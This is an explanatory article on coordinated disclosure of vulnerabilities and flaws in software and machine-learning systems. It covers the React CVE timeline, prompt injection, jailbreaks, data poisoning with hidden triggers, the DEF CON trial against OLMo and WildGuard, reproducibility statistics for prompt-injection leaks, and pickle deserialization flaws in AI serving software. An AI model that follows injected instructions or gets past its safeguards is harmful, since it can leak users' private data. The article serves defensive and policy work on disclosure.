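# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for machine-learning systems and their pipelines

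## How is a flaw in ordinary software disclosed?

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), someone who finds a vulnerability in a product tells the maker privately, the maker fixes it, and the two inform the public on an agreed date. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security, for example by reading data or running commands without permission. CVD developed around ordinary software, where the maker can change the code and users can install the new version.

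Companies now also release machine-learning systems, programs whose behavior comes mostly from patterns in data and much less from rules that a programmer wrote. People find vulnerabilities in these systems, as well as flaws in a wider sense, meaning behavior or conditions that violate a system's stated or implied policy on safety, security or use. A chatbot that gives instructions its developer meant it to refuse has a flaw, even if no one's data is at risk. How far CVD can cover such flaws depends on what each party is expected to do, which is easiest to see in a case from ordinary software.

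### One vulnerability, from report to notice

React is a free library that web developers use to build pages. Some of its newer features let a visitor's browser call functions on the website's server. React packs each call into a web request and unpacks it on the server. In late November 2025 the security researcher Lachlan Davidson found that an attacker without an account or password could send a request that made the server run the attacker's commands as React unpacked it. Davidson reported the flaw on November 29, and it became public on December 3, according to the timeline React (2025) published with the fix.

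CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, first edition 2017) distinguishes the finder, the reporter, the vendor (called the maker here), the deployer, who runs the product and has to install the fix, and the coordinator, who steps in when the others need help. One person often fills two roles, and Davidson was both finder and reporter. Meta, where React began, and the React team acted as maker, and everyone who ran a website on the affected code was a deployer. Nobody needed a coordinator, because Meta answered.

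He sent the report through Meta's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for valid reports. A software maker doesn't have to pay for reports, but it does need a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP), a public statement of what outsiders may test, how they should report, and what they can expect in return. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, describes what a good policy contains. The agencies recommend the widest possible scope for testing, because attackers do not respect arbitrary boundaries, but say researchers should intrude only as far as needed to confirm a weakness. A maker may forbid, for example, copying data, planting malware or knocking a service offline.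 The agencies also tell makers not to silence researchers with blanket non-disclosure agreements. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to have such policies, and a US directive requires the same of federal civilian agencies. For American software companies a VDP is mostly voluntary, though it is one of the goals in CISA's Secure by Design pledge.

The law may treat breaking into a product to test it like any other break-in. A VDP should therefore include a safe harbor, a promise not to suspend or take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. In the sample wording from CISA and its partners, the supplier treats the research as authorized, promises not to pursue a case, and agrees to make the authorization known if a third party sues. The supplier's promise binds only itself, so it cannot prevent such a suit. US federal prosecutors are instructed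 to decline cases where the evidence shows good-faith research, but this internal guidance gives researchers no enforceable right, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*.

Meta's security staff confirmed Davidson's report within a day. This step, called triage, involves deciding whether a report is valid, how serious it is and who must act. CISA and its partners suggest acknowledging a report within two or three business days and keeping it out of the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook it or leak it. To express severity, makers generally use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 that reflects how much damage an attacker could do and how easily. React's vulnerability scored 10.0. The score is a limited guide to what to fix first, because a high-scoring vulnerability in a product with few users may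 matter less than a middling one in a product that runs a power grid. The agencies recommend a separate method for ranking reports, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

By December 1 the React team had a fix. They spent the next two days working with hosting companies and the open-source projects that build on React to check the fix and put temporary blocks in place. The team told users not to rely on the blocks. CERT/CC warns that, at this stage, some makers block only the demonstration that the finder sent and leave other routes to the same weakness open.

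All this took place under an embargo, the agreed period during which those who know about a flaw keep it from the public. The React team had to tell people outside the team, because several popular frameworks contained the vulnerable code and their users needed updates too. But each additional person who knows could leak the flaw, and secrecy doesn't stop others from finding it independently. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim negotiated a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions over a weakness in the Linux kernel, but it lasted only hours. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, third parties had independently found the same class of vulnerability and published it before any distribution had a patch ready.

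On December 3 the React team released corrected versions and disclosed the vulnerability as CVE-2025-55182. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A CVE record is a public entry for one known vulnerability, with a unique number that lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The nonprofit MITRE runs the program and CISA sponsors it, but many of the numbers are assigned by CVE numbering authorities (CNAs), organizations with permission to assign them, often for their own products. There were 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, and the program held about 327,000 records that April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). If the software's maker is not a CNA, the maker or the person reporting the flaw can ask the program for a number. By late 2026 the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,000 vulnerabilities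 for the year, more than double its total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

A good CVE record also gives the flaw's root cause, which the assigner picks from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of weakness types. The React flaw belongs under "deserialization of untrusted data", which means unpacking input from an untrusted source without checking it enough. A maker who knows the type can search the rest of its code for the same mistake, as CISA and its partners urge.

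A flaw in shared code can receive more than one CVE number. Infosecurity Magazine's *React.js Hit by Maximum-Severity 'React2Shell' Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the team behind Next.js, one of the frameworks that contained the vulnerable React code, published its own notice on the same day under a second number, CVE-2025-66478.

The maker publishes an advisory that states which versions are affected and what users should do. React's advisory listed four vulnerable versions and three corrected ones, gave upgrade commands for each affected framework, credited Davidson, and withheld the technical details until more users had updated. Some makers skip the advisory and include the repair in a routine update. CERT/CC calls this a silent fix and discourages it, because deployers who do not know that an update fixes a flaw are less likely to install it.

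Attackers also learn where to look from the published notice. A working public exploit, meaning code that uses the vulnerability, began to circulate about 30 hours after the notice, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025). On December 5 CISA added the vulnerability to its catalog of those that attackers are known to be using, as recorded in GCVE's public database entry, *CVE-2025-55182*. By then the maker had largely finished its work, but the deployers had barely begun theirs.

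Four days from report to notice is very quick. The report was obviously urgent, React's maker had a security team on call, and the fix fitted into a software update. Many makers lack these advantages. Users of an online service may not need to install anything, because the company that makes the service also runs it and can repair the fault on its own servers. CERT/CC observes that companies disclose such faults publicly less often, which matters for AI products because people use many of them only through a website.

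### When the maker does not answer

If Meta had ignored the report, Davidson could have gone to CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that has brokered disclosures between finders and makers since 1988. CERT/CC advises reporters to try the maker first and to call in a coordinator if they hear nothing for about two weeks. Reporters may also go to it directly when a weakness affects many makers or when they want to stay anonymous. It often declines cases when a product has few users or the evidence is thin. If it accepts, it contacts the maker and plans to publish, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact. If the maker doesn't respond, CERT/CC tries to alert companies that build on the product, sends the maker a reminder, and publishes an advisory called a Vulnerability Note. A maker who disputes the finding can have its own statement printed word for word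 in the Note. CISA plays a similar role and, under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, may also publish after 45 days if a maker is unresponsive.

Coordinators are useful when a flaw affects products from more than one company. CERT/CC's note *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (November 16, 2026) describes how several archive tools and packaging systems compared file names differently from Apple's file system, which let a local attacker overwrite protected files. Several makers had to assign CVE numbers and issue patches for what was essentially one mistake.

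CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* justifies publishing weaknesses that have no patch by pointing to researchers' incentives. Researchers who see no credible route to publication often feel they must go public themselves to pressure the maker into acting, sometimes with working exploits attached, and a known publication date gives them a reason to wait. CERT/CC's staff think 45 days is already difficult for a large organization to meet and doubt that a shorter period would help. They will publish sooner if attackers are using the weakness, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

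The deadline is a compromise between two older positions, that a finder should immediately tell everyone everything and that a finder should never tell anyone. Immediate publication, or full disclosure, informs users and attackers at the same time. Silence leaves users exposed to anyone who finds the flaw later and removes much of the pressure on the maker to fix it. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes an extract from the guide citing earlier research that found neither extreme best for society. CERT/CC announced its 45-day rule in October 2000 (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software, later popularized a 90-day limit, which both it and Anthropic decided to shorten in 2026.

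People used to call the process "responsible disclosure", but makers thought it irresponsible to publish before a patch, while finders thought it irresponsible to leave a flaw unfixed for months. CERT/CC and many others now prefer "coordinated disclosure", which describes the procedure without assigning blame. Two international standards set out this procedure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the maker's communication with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the maker's internal work between those steps.

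### The parts of a machine-learning pipeline

Davidson had little trouble working out whom to tell. A machine-learning product has more parts, and they tend to have different owners. The machine-learning pipeline is the whole chain from collecting data to the finished product. Suppose a bank wants a website assistant that answers customers' questions and can look up their accounts. The bank downloads a language model that the developer has released for anyone to use, and runs it on its own computers.

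| Part | What it is in the bank's case | Who usually owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages, books and sample conversations from which the model learned; perhaps transcripts of the bank's own calls | Authors, websites and data suppliers own the sources; the model developer chooses among them |
| Training code | Programs that run the data through the model and adjust it, usually on top of free libraries such as PyTorch | The model developer, and the open-source projects behind the libraries |
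| Model weights | The numbers learned in training, which determine how the model behaves | The model developer |
| Model file | The file that stores the weights so that others can copy and load them | Whoever made that copy; a hosting site such as Hugging Face often distributes it |
| Serving software | The program that loads the file and answers requests, such as vLLM | An open-source project or a cloud company; the bank runs its own installation |
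| Application or agent | The chat window, the bank's instructions to the model, and its access to accounts; an agent can also act, for instance by making a transfer | The bank, or a contractor |

If the bank had instead rented access to a model over the internet, one company would typically control everything from the choice of data to the serving software, and the bank would own only the last row. A report about the assistant might then concern the bank's part, the model company's part, or how the two fit together, and the person who found the flaw usually cannot see inside either part.

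Some faults have no obvious owner. CERT/CC ran into this when it published a Note on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. An attacker can alter inputs to fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. The inventors of the method had not put it into anyone's product. The right people to tell were the developers who had, but no one had a list of them or a reliable way to learn whether a given product contained such a model.

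Ordinary vulnerabilities occur in the pipeline, since the training code, the serving software and the application are all software. Three other kinds of attack are specific to models or take a new form there. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them when the assistant processes that content on someone else's behalf. Language models receive the owner's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, and have no dependable way to tell them apart. The harm depends largely on the application, since an assistant that can move money can do more damage than one that can only chat.

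A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block, and it is universal if it works across many harmful requests. The attacker is normally the user. When someone jailbreaks a bank's model, the bank's computers may stay secure and no customer need lose any data, which is one reason people disagree about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

Data poisoning happens much earlier, when someone plants material in the training data so that the resulting model behaves in an unwanted way, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears. That person may have edited only a public web page, and the effect may appear months later in the product of a company that never saw the data. The React team could find the faulty code and ship a corrected version, but a poisoned model's unwanted behavior is spread through its weights, so its developer may have to trace the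 planted material, remove it and train again.

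## Which faults in a machine-learning system count as vulnerabilities?

Security staff conventionally ask whether a fault breaks a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, whether it exposes information, lets someone corrupt data or results, or puts the system out of action. One position in the debate over machine learning is that this test is enough. Suppose a customer types an odd request into a bank's AI assistant and the reply contains another customer's account details. On this view, the fault is a vulnerability because it breaks confidentiality, just as it would be if a badly written database query had caused the leak.

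The opposing position is that learned behavior needs its own rules. An assistant may leak a record on one attempt and refuse on the next ten. Nobody can point to a faulty line of code, because no programmer wrote the behavior. And many of the harms people want to report, such as a hiring model that favors one group, involve no attacker and no breach.

Whether a fault is classed as a vulnerability can affect whether anyone fixes it. US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that people usually take "known" to mean those with a CVE number. Commercial scanning tools look for the same numbers, so the people who run an affected system may never learn of a fault without one.

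### Does the ordinary test already cover models?

*Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper by Dempsey and Grotto (November 2021), sorted the known attacks on models by the security property each one breaks. Querying a model to infer what its training data contained breaks confidentiality. Planting bad training data breaks integrity, as does altering an input so that the model misreads it. Making the outputs untrustworthy can break availability by forcing the owner to switch the system off. Because every attack fit one of these properties, Dempsey and Grotto concluded that existing practice for handling vulnerabilities already applied to models. They still wanted disclosure policies to name training data, algorithms and models explicitly. Dempsey explained in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people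 had treated AI as outside existing rules for so long that many would not realize the policies covered it.

The argument covers only deliberate attacks, because Dempsey and Grotto set accidental failures aside. It therefore does not apply to the biased hiring model, or to the two cases in which lawyers filed court briefs containing precedents that a chatbot had invented. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) cite those briefs as examples of harm without an attacker, since the lawyers, their clients and the courts all suffered.

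Dempsey and Grotto also conceded that disclosure works differently when no one knows how to fix the fault. A finder keeps quiet for 45 or 90 days to give the maker time for a repair. If the weakness lies in the way all such models learn, the maker may be no closer to a fix when that period ends, and the delay will have achieved little. Dempsey and Grotto therefore expected makers to put more effort into limiting damage, and sometimes to withdraw a model or never deploy it. Spring and colleagues report that academics who study attacks on models customarily publish without warning.

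Researchers can at least follow the ordinary disclosure procedure to the end for a fault that a model learned in training. In 2023 Google researchers published a way to make ChatGPT reveal pieces of its training data, after telling OpenAI privately and waiting 90 days (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*).

The reasoning in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* implies that ChatGPT's model had no vulnerability. NVIDIA asks whether a model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the fault is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both is almost always no. A model that reveals memorized data or mislabels a doctored image is still turning inputs into outputs the way its training shaped it to. NVIDIA compares the model to a database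 under SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into an input such as a web form. The database executes the commands as designed, and the vulnerability is in the website that passed them on unchecked.

The comparison fits the bank's case well. The assistant could leak the record only because the bank had let the model read every customer's account, no matter who was asking. The bank can fix this in its own code without changing the model's weights. Both camps would call this a vulnerability, and NVIDIA's argument determines only who should fix it and whose product the CVE record should name.

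The comparison fits less well when the secret is in the weights. Anyone who downloads the model file can query it without going through a bank or website, and the developer's remedy is to release a new version of the model, which is the kind of change CVE records exist to announce. The appeal to intended behavior would also rule out ordinary bugs, since a buggy program executes its instructions exactly as written. NVIDIA's other question is a stronger objection, because a CVE number that applied equally to every model wouldn't help anyone decide what to replace. The one exception NVIDIA allows is a deliberately poisoned model, which may merit a CVE number because the planted behavior is in one identifiable set of weights.

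In *Securing AI*, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied existing disclosure policies to a set of typical machine-learning attacks and noted where they fit poorly. Patches often fix only part of the problem and can make the model perform worse. Makers may therefore leave a system vulnerable for as long as people use it, much as old versions of Windows stay vulnerable once Microsoft stops supporting them. Where a system adapts to its user, one person's copy may have a weakness that another's lacks. CSET expected the burden of protection to shift from makers to users. It recommended that disclosures address users more directly and include working demonstrations, since the owner of a customized model may have no other way to learn whether the attack works on it.

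CSET added that attacks on models were brittle and had done less damage in the real world than in the laboratory. The obstacles it had in mind, such as changing light, noisy transmission and backup sensors, hamper attempts to fool a camera. Text hidden in an email arrives intact, so CSET's reassurance does not apply well to prompt injection.

### Could a model have a CVE number?

CERT/CC's Note on classifiers trained by gradient descent had no CVE number. Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC, asked what would happen if it got one.

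Spring and colleagues used CVSS to score the flaw that lets an attacker fool a classifier. An attacker might reach the classifier over a network, automate the attack, and need neither an account nor any action by a user, all of which raise the score. Fooling the classifier corrupts its results, and if the classifier steers a car, the damage spreads to the car, which may crash. They therefore rated the impact on integrity and availability as high. Even with no loss of confidentiality, the score came to 10.0, the maximum. They doubted that it meant much, because CVSS measures a reasonable worst case, and an algorithm can be used in so many products that no one can say which worst case is reasonable.

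Spring and colleagues applied the CVE program's 2020 rules for assigning vulnerability numbers. These rules leave the definition of a vulnerability largely to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) handling the report, which should accept a fault that violates a product's security policy and may accept any new fault with a negative impact. Spring and colleagues suggested treating a classifier's acceptable error rate as its security policy, which an attacker could violate by repeatedly feeding it normally rare inputs until its errors exceed that rate. Under the rules, if developers can use a method safely, each product that uses it carelessly gets its own number, but if no safe way exists, one number covers the method itself. Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions, has known errors, but programmers know how to work around them, so only the products that mishandle them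 would get numbers. Nobody knew a safe way to train a classifier by gradient descent, so by the letter of the rules, gradient descent itself should have received a single CVE number.

Several people at CERT/CC disagreed with numbering the flaw as a vulnerability and thought it belonged in the CWE list, as a type of weakness. Nobody owns gradient descent, and many models never receive input from an attacker. Many organizations also require their staff to fix every numbered vulnerability promptly, and this one would have had no fix. Spring and colleagues did not resolve the disagreement or make a recommendation.

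A trained model is an easier candidate for a CVE record because it has versions and usually an owner. The test case was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two popular models for detecting people in images. A CVE record for those models could carry specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern of heat is much harder to make than a print. But every trained model was open to some attack, so every release would start out with an open CVE record, most with a critical score. Spring and colleagues worried that this would make researchers less willing to share their models.

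CVE numbers have been assigned haphazardly to faults in machine-learning systems. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in its Face ID login, by improving the machine-learning models. Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE number because outsiders could build a copy of its model from the scores it gave out, although Cattell and colleagues note that this took a great many examples. Researchers got malicious files past Cylance's antivirus model by appending text strings from a popular video game. That attack was surely easier, yet it received a CERT/CC Note and no CVE number. AI companies also set their own terms for what they will accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined these terms in the policies of 264 vendors.

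### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues prefer to keep the definition of a vulnerability unchanged and handle other faults through a parallel procedure, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design", so a fault counts as a flaw if it contradicts what the maker has written down.

The reason for this definition is that everyone expects models to make mistakes. One missed email is normal for a spam filter, and even thousands may only call for fresh training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. Bias is even harder to judge, because a finder can pick examples that make a fair model look unfair, and a maker can dismiss sound evidence by citing figures that no one else is allowed to see.

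The written standard is an extended version of the model card, a document published with a model that describes what the model is for and how well it performs. Cattell and colleagues want the card to state the maker's intent in claims precise enough to test, for example that a malware detector raises a false alarm on one harmless file in 1,000 and misses one malicious file in ten, for every customer with more than 100 machines. They also want it to state the scope, chiefly by listing known problems that the maker cannot or will not fix within the next year, and to cover the whole system. A language model may be capable of hate speech, but if the developer adds a filter and claims that it blocks hate speech, any that gets through is a flaw.

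The finder submits sample inputs, the outputs they produced, and an argument that these contradict the card. The maker checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behavior violates the card. The maker may ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds. A finder who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which Cattell and colleagues call the main component of the scheme. The panel can ask for the maker's confidential data, decide whether it refutes the report, and withhold the data from the finder if necessary. Policymakers already planned to have outside experts audit AI systems, and Cattell and colleagues suggest the same people could sit on the panel. An accepted flaw would go into a public list modeled on CVE.

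Automated verification is also new. Software reruns the finder's samples to confirm the behavior, adds them to the maker's tests, and reruns them periodically, because a problem that disappears in one version of a model can return in the next. This matters most for models that people use over the internet, because their makers can change them at any time, and a user who can no longer reproduce a fault cannot tell whether the maker fixed it.

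A maker could avoid most of this by claiming very little. Cattell and colleagues say the card for Mistral's base model, which other developers build on, is too sparse for their process. For general-purpose models, they propose a common-use clause, which brings a purpose into scope once a certain share of users rely on the model for it, even if the maker never mentioned it. They don't specify the share, and companies would do the counting at first. The panel could also recommend publishing a harmful flaw that fell outside the scope.

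Cattell and colleagues planned to try the scheme at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024. In *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, an AI Village note for the event, Cattell acknowledged that the process was untested and that the paper therefore said little about its drawbacks. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. The organizers deliberately wrote a model card that OLMo could not satisfy. According to McGregor and colleagues, 495 participants prepared 200 reports over two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

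The plan had called for independent experts to settle disputes, but staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports, while volunteers helped the hackers argue their side. The trial therefore did little to test independent adjudication, which Cattell and colleagues considered the most important part of the scheme. Verification worked somewhat better because the platform logged every prompt and output, which stopped participants from hiding the runs in which OLMo behaved well. But the automated scoring tools confused people more than they helped, and the judges had to treat each report as a small scientific paper.

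The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the hacker had shown only one more example of a known kind of failure, without a wider pattern. On the first day they began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Many jailbreaks came in at the $50 level, and by evening the judges had excluded them from it. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his first single prompts, and again when jailbreaks stopped qualifying after he had earned some of the $50 awards. He kept talking to the panel, learned to demonstrate patterns, and earned $2,350 in total. The judges also discovered that they had been wrong to expect a guaranteed refusal when WildGuard caught a harmful request, because it only instructed OLMo to refuse.

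If a flaw is defined as a departure from the maker's own documentation, the maker can remove the flaw by editing the documentation. This happened with one report on OLMo. The model card could be read as endorsing legal advice, and a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave it, sometimes with invented content. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to rule out legal advice. The change warned users who read the card, but OLMo kept giving the same answers. The definition's common-use clause is meant to prevent this, and it could apply here because people do ask chatbots for legal advice.

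### How often must a flaw appear?

The DEF CON judges wanted patterns because a single bad answer proves little about a system whose answers vary from run to run. How much a few bad answers prove can be calculated.

Say a finder hides an instruction in a web page and has an AI agent read the page 50 times. In 3 of the 50 runs the agent sends the user's private data to the finder. The observed rate is 6%, but another 50 runs might give one leak or seven. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty. For an observed rate p in n trials, its ends are

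(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 50 this comes to (0.098 ± 0.076) / 1.077, or about 2% to 16%.

An attacker who can retry doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. At 6%, that chance passes one half on the twelfth attempt and is about 95% after 50. If the true rate is at the bottom of the interval, the chance after 50 attempts is still nearly two in three.

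This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody stops them. The calculation changes if a company notices the first few attempts and blocks the rest, or if the agent is vulnerable only in certain set-ups, since repeating the attack on any other set-up achieves nothing. But an attacker can make 50 attempts at once by sending the same text to 50 people.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) requires an attack in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as a condition for every submission, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to third-party prompt injection and any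 resulting data theft. The announcement gives no figure for the program's other categories, such as getting around account bans, and it excludes jailbreaks, whose severity needs a separate scale.

The hidden instruction clearly belongs in the category with the threshold, and it fails to meet it. Even the top of its interval, 16%, is far below half, though an attacker with 50 attempts would very probably succeed. It may still qualify under program rules quoted in the critique, which say OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. However, ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that issues must also be consistently reproducible. A researcher whose exploit leaks data in 6% of attempts would struggle to predict which of these rules OpenAI would apply.

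The threshold saves work. Someone checking the report must run the attack 49 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a 6% flaw at least once, but only five times for a flaw that appears in half of all runs. That difference matters to a team with a long queue, though software could do most of the runs. But a rate alone is a poor measure of danger, which also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and what one success is worth. The announcement also doesn't specify how many trials to run. A flaw with a true rate of exactly 50% would reach 25 successes in 50 runs only about 56% of the time, so whether a borderline report passes depends largely on luck.

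A fault in ordinary software can count as a vulnerability even if exploiting it depends on chance. Some vulnerabilities work only when two operations happen to finish in a particular order, and attackers repeat the attempt until that happens. CVSS gives a lower score to an attack that is hard to carry out, but still treats the fault as a vulnerability. Treating a prompt injection that succeeds in 6% of attempts the same way would mean recording the success rate and the number of trials, then letting them affect the priority of the report.

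A low leak rate also makes a repair hard to verify. If the maker changes the agent and then sees no leaks in 50 new runs, the Wilson interval runs from zero to about 7%, which still includes the original 6%. Bringing the upper end below 1% would take about 380 runs without a leak.

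## How are flaws in machine-learning software and model files disclosed?

The software around a model is more predictable than the model's answers. A serving program usually either runs an attacker's command or doesn't, and a maintainer can find the faulty line and fix it in a new version. Disclosure for training frameworks and serving software therefore works much as it did for React, with CVE records, advisories and corrected releases. Problems arise mainly because these projects copy code from one another, and because some of them are designed to run other people's code.

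### One flaw, copied from program to program

In 2024 researchers at the security firm Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models, accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them and unpacked them with pickle, Python's built-in tool for turning objects into bytes and back. A pickle holds both data and instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries out those instructions while unpacking, as CERT/CC explains in a Note on another program. Anyone who gets a program to unpack a pickle they made can therefore run commands on its machine. React's vulnerability was of the same type, deserialization of untrusted data. Meta responded quickly, replacing pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data.

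Oligo then found nearly identical code in competing programs, according to Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*. Developers had adapted whole files from one another's projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both.

| Software | Maintainer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | October 2024, CVE-2024-50050: JSON replaced pickle |
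| vLLM | Open-source project | May 2025, CVE-2025-30165: a safe engine replaced the vulnerable one as the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | May 2025, CVE-2025-23254: the program now checks a cryptographic code on each message |
| Max Server | Modular | June 2025, CVE-2025-60455: msgpack, a data-only format, replaced pickle |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Maintainers acknowledged the analysis, but their fixes were incomplete |
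| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft, for research | No fix |

Package managers, which install the libraries a program needs, can warn users when one of those libraries gets a CVE record. They do not track pasted files, so a repair to vLLM did not fix the copy in SGLang. A CVE record also lists only the product in which someone found the flaw. A user of Max Server searching for its name would have found no record of this flaw until June 2025, eight months after Meta's fix showed attackers what to look for. A report on copied code should therefore go to every maintainer who has the copy, ideally under one embargo.

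Coordination through CERT/CC only helps if the maintainers answer. In March 2026 Igor Stepansky, writing for Orca Security, published two more places where SGLang unpickled data from unauthenticated senders, and a similar flaw in a script for replaying crash records. He had reported them through CERT/CC, but the maintainers had not responded when he published. Version 0.5.10 later fixed all three, according to CERT/CC's April 7 revision of its note. On May 18 CERT/CC published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), again without a patch or a reply from the maintainers.

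CERT/CC published two more Notes in July. *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported that the maintainers had again not responded, but had begun to replace pickle with msgpack. They were evidently working on the problem without talking to the people who reported it. Two weeks later, the second Note disclosed six more vulnerabilities, still without a patch, which brought the total to 13 in less than five months. CERT/CC could only advise deployers to keep the service off untrusted networks, switch off features they did not need, and change the setting that left pickle on by default.

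### How common are repeated flaws?

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 688 GitHub projects that provide reusable software for training, serving or connecting models, along with the vulnerabilities disclosed in such software since January 2024. After merging duplicate records, they had 251 vulnerabilities, 232 of which had enough public detail to show how an attacker triggers them. They grouped these by the job the affected code does and the type of flaw.

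The same combinations appeared in several projects. Sixteen vulnerabilities in four projects let an attacker exhaust the resources of a serving program. Thirteen, also in four projects, let users get past access controls. Eleven in seven projects made a server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing, which can expose machines on its internal network. Nine in five projects involved unsafe unpacking of model files. These make up 49 of the 232, or about a fifth. All 251 vulnerabilities came from only 18 projects, which may reflect where researchers look more than how safe other projects are.

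Dong and colleagues point out that a flaw can also recur when developers independently build the same features in similar ways. LLaMA-Factory, a tool for further training of existing models, let a user name an adapter (a small file of extra weights that modifies a model) and unpacked the file unsafely. The competing tool ms-swift had the same weakness, but a search for copied code would have missed it because ms-swift passed the file's location through a system command, while LLaMA-Factory used ordinary function calls.

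InfraScope, a set of language-model agents, was built to test whether a public record of one vulnerability could lead to related ones. The agents work out how the attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation in a known vulnerability, look for code that does the same job in another project, and where possible test what they find in an isolated container. Starting from eight known vulnerabilities, InfraScope examined 20 projects and reported 31 candidates, of which manual review confirmed 24. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent given the same starting points, found 25 real flaws but raised 39 false alarms, compared with InfraScope's seven. The three tools in the comparison found 69 real flaws between them, so InfraScope and Claude Code each missed about two thirds. InfraScope missed flaws mainly because it looked for close relatives of each known vulnerability, while the other two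 tools searched more loosely for the same general type of flaw. It also stopped after three rounds of inspection per project.

InfraScope found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including those from a separate test on the agent program OpenClaw. When the paper appeared, makers had acknowledged 11 and four had CVE numbers. An attacker can run the same kind of search from the same public record, so every advisory now gives maintainers of similar projects a reason to check their own code the day it comes out. Each advisory also brings them more reports to triage, and most of those would be wrong if they came from a tool that performed as Claude Code did in this test.

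### Model files that run code when opened

The LLaMA-Factory flaw involved a model file, and for years, opening such a file could run a stranger's code. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, saved models with pickle, which was convenient because it can store almost any Python object. A file with a malicious instruction could still contain a working model, so the victim might notice nothing.

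There are two main defenses. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, developed safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and labels, so loading it runs no code from the file. PyTorch added a restricted way of loading files in the old format, which accepts weights and refuses most other things, and made it the default in 2025. Hosting sites also scan uploaded pickles for calls to dangerous functions.

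Scanning is the weaker defense because it depends on knowing every dangerous function in advance. SGLang's SafeUnpickler worked this way, refusing anything on a list of forbidden items. The list was incomplete, and one of the vulnerabilities CERT/CC published in July 2026 was a way around the tool. Another arose when SGLang loaded weights from a Hugging Face repository. For older files, it could fall back on PyTorch's unrestricted loader, which bypassed the safe default.

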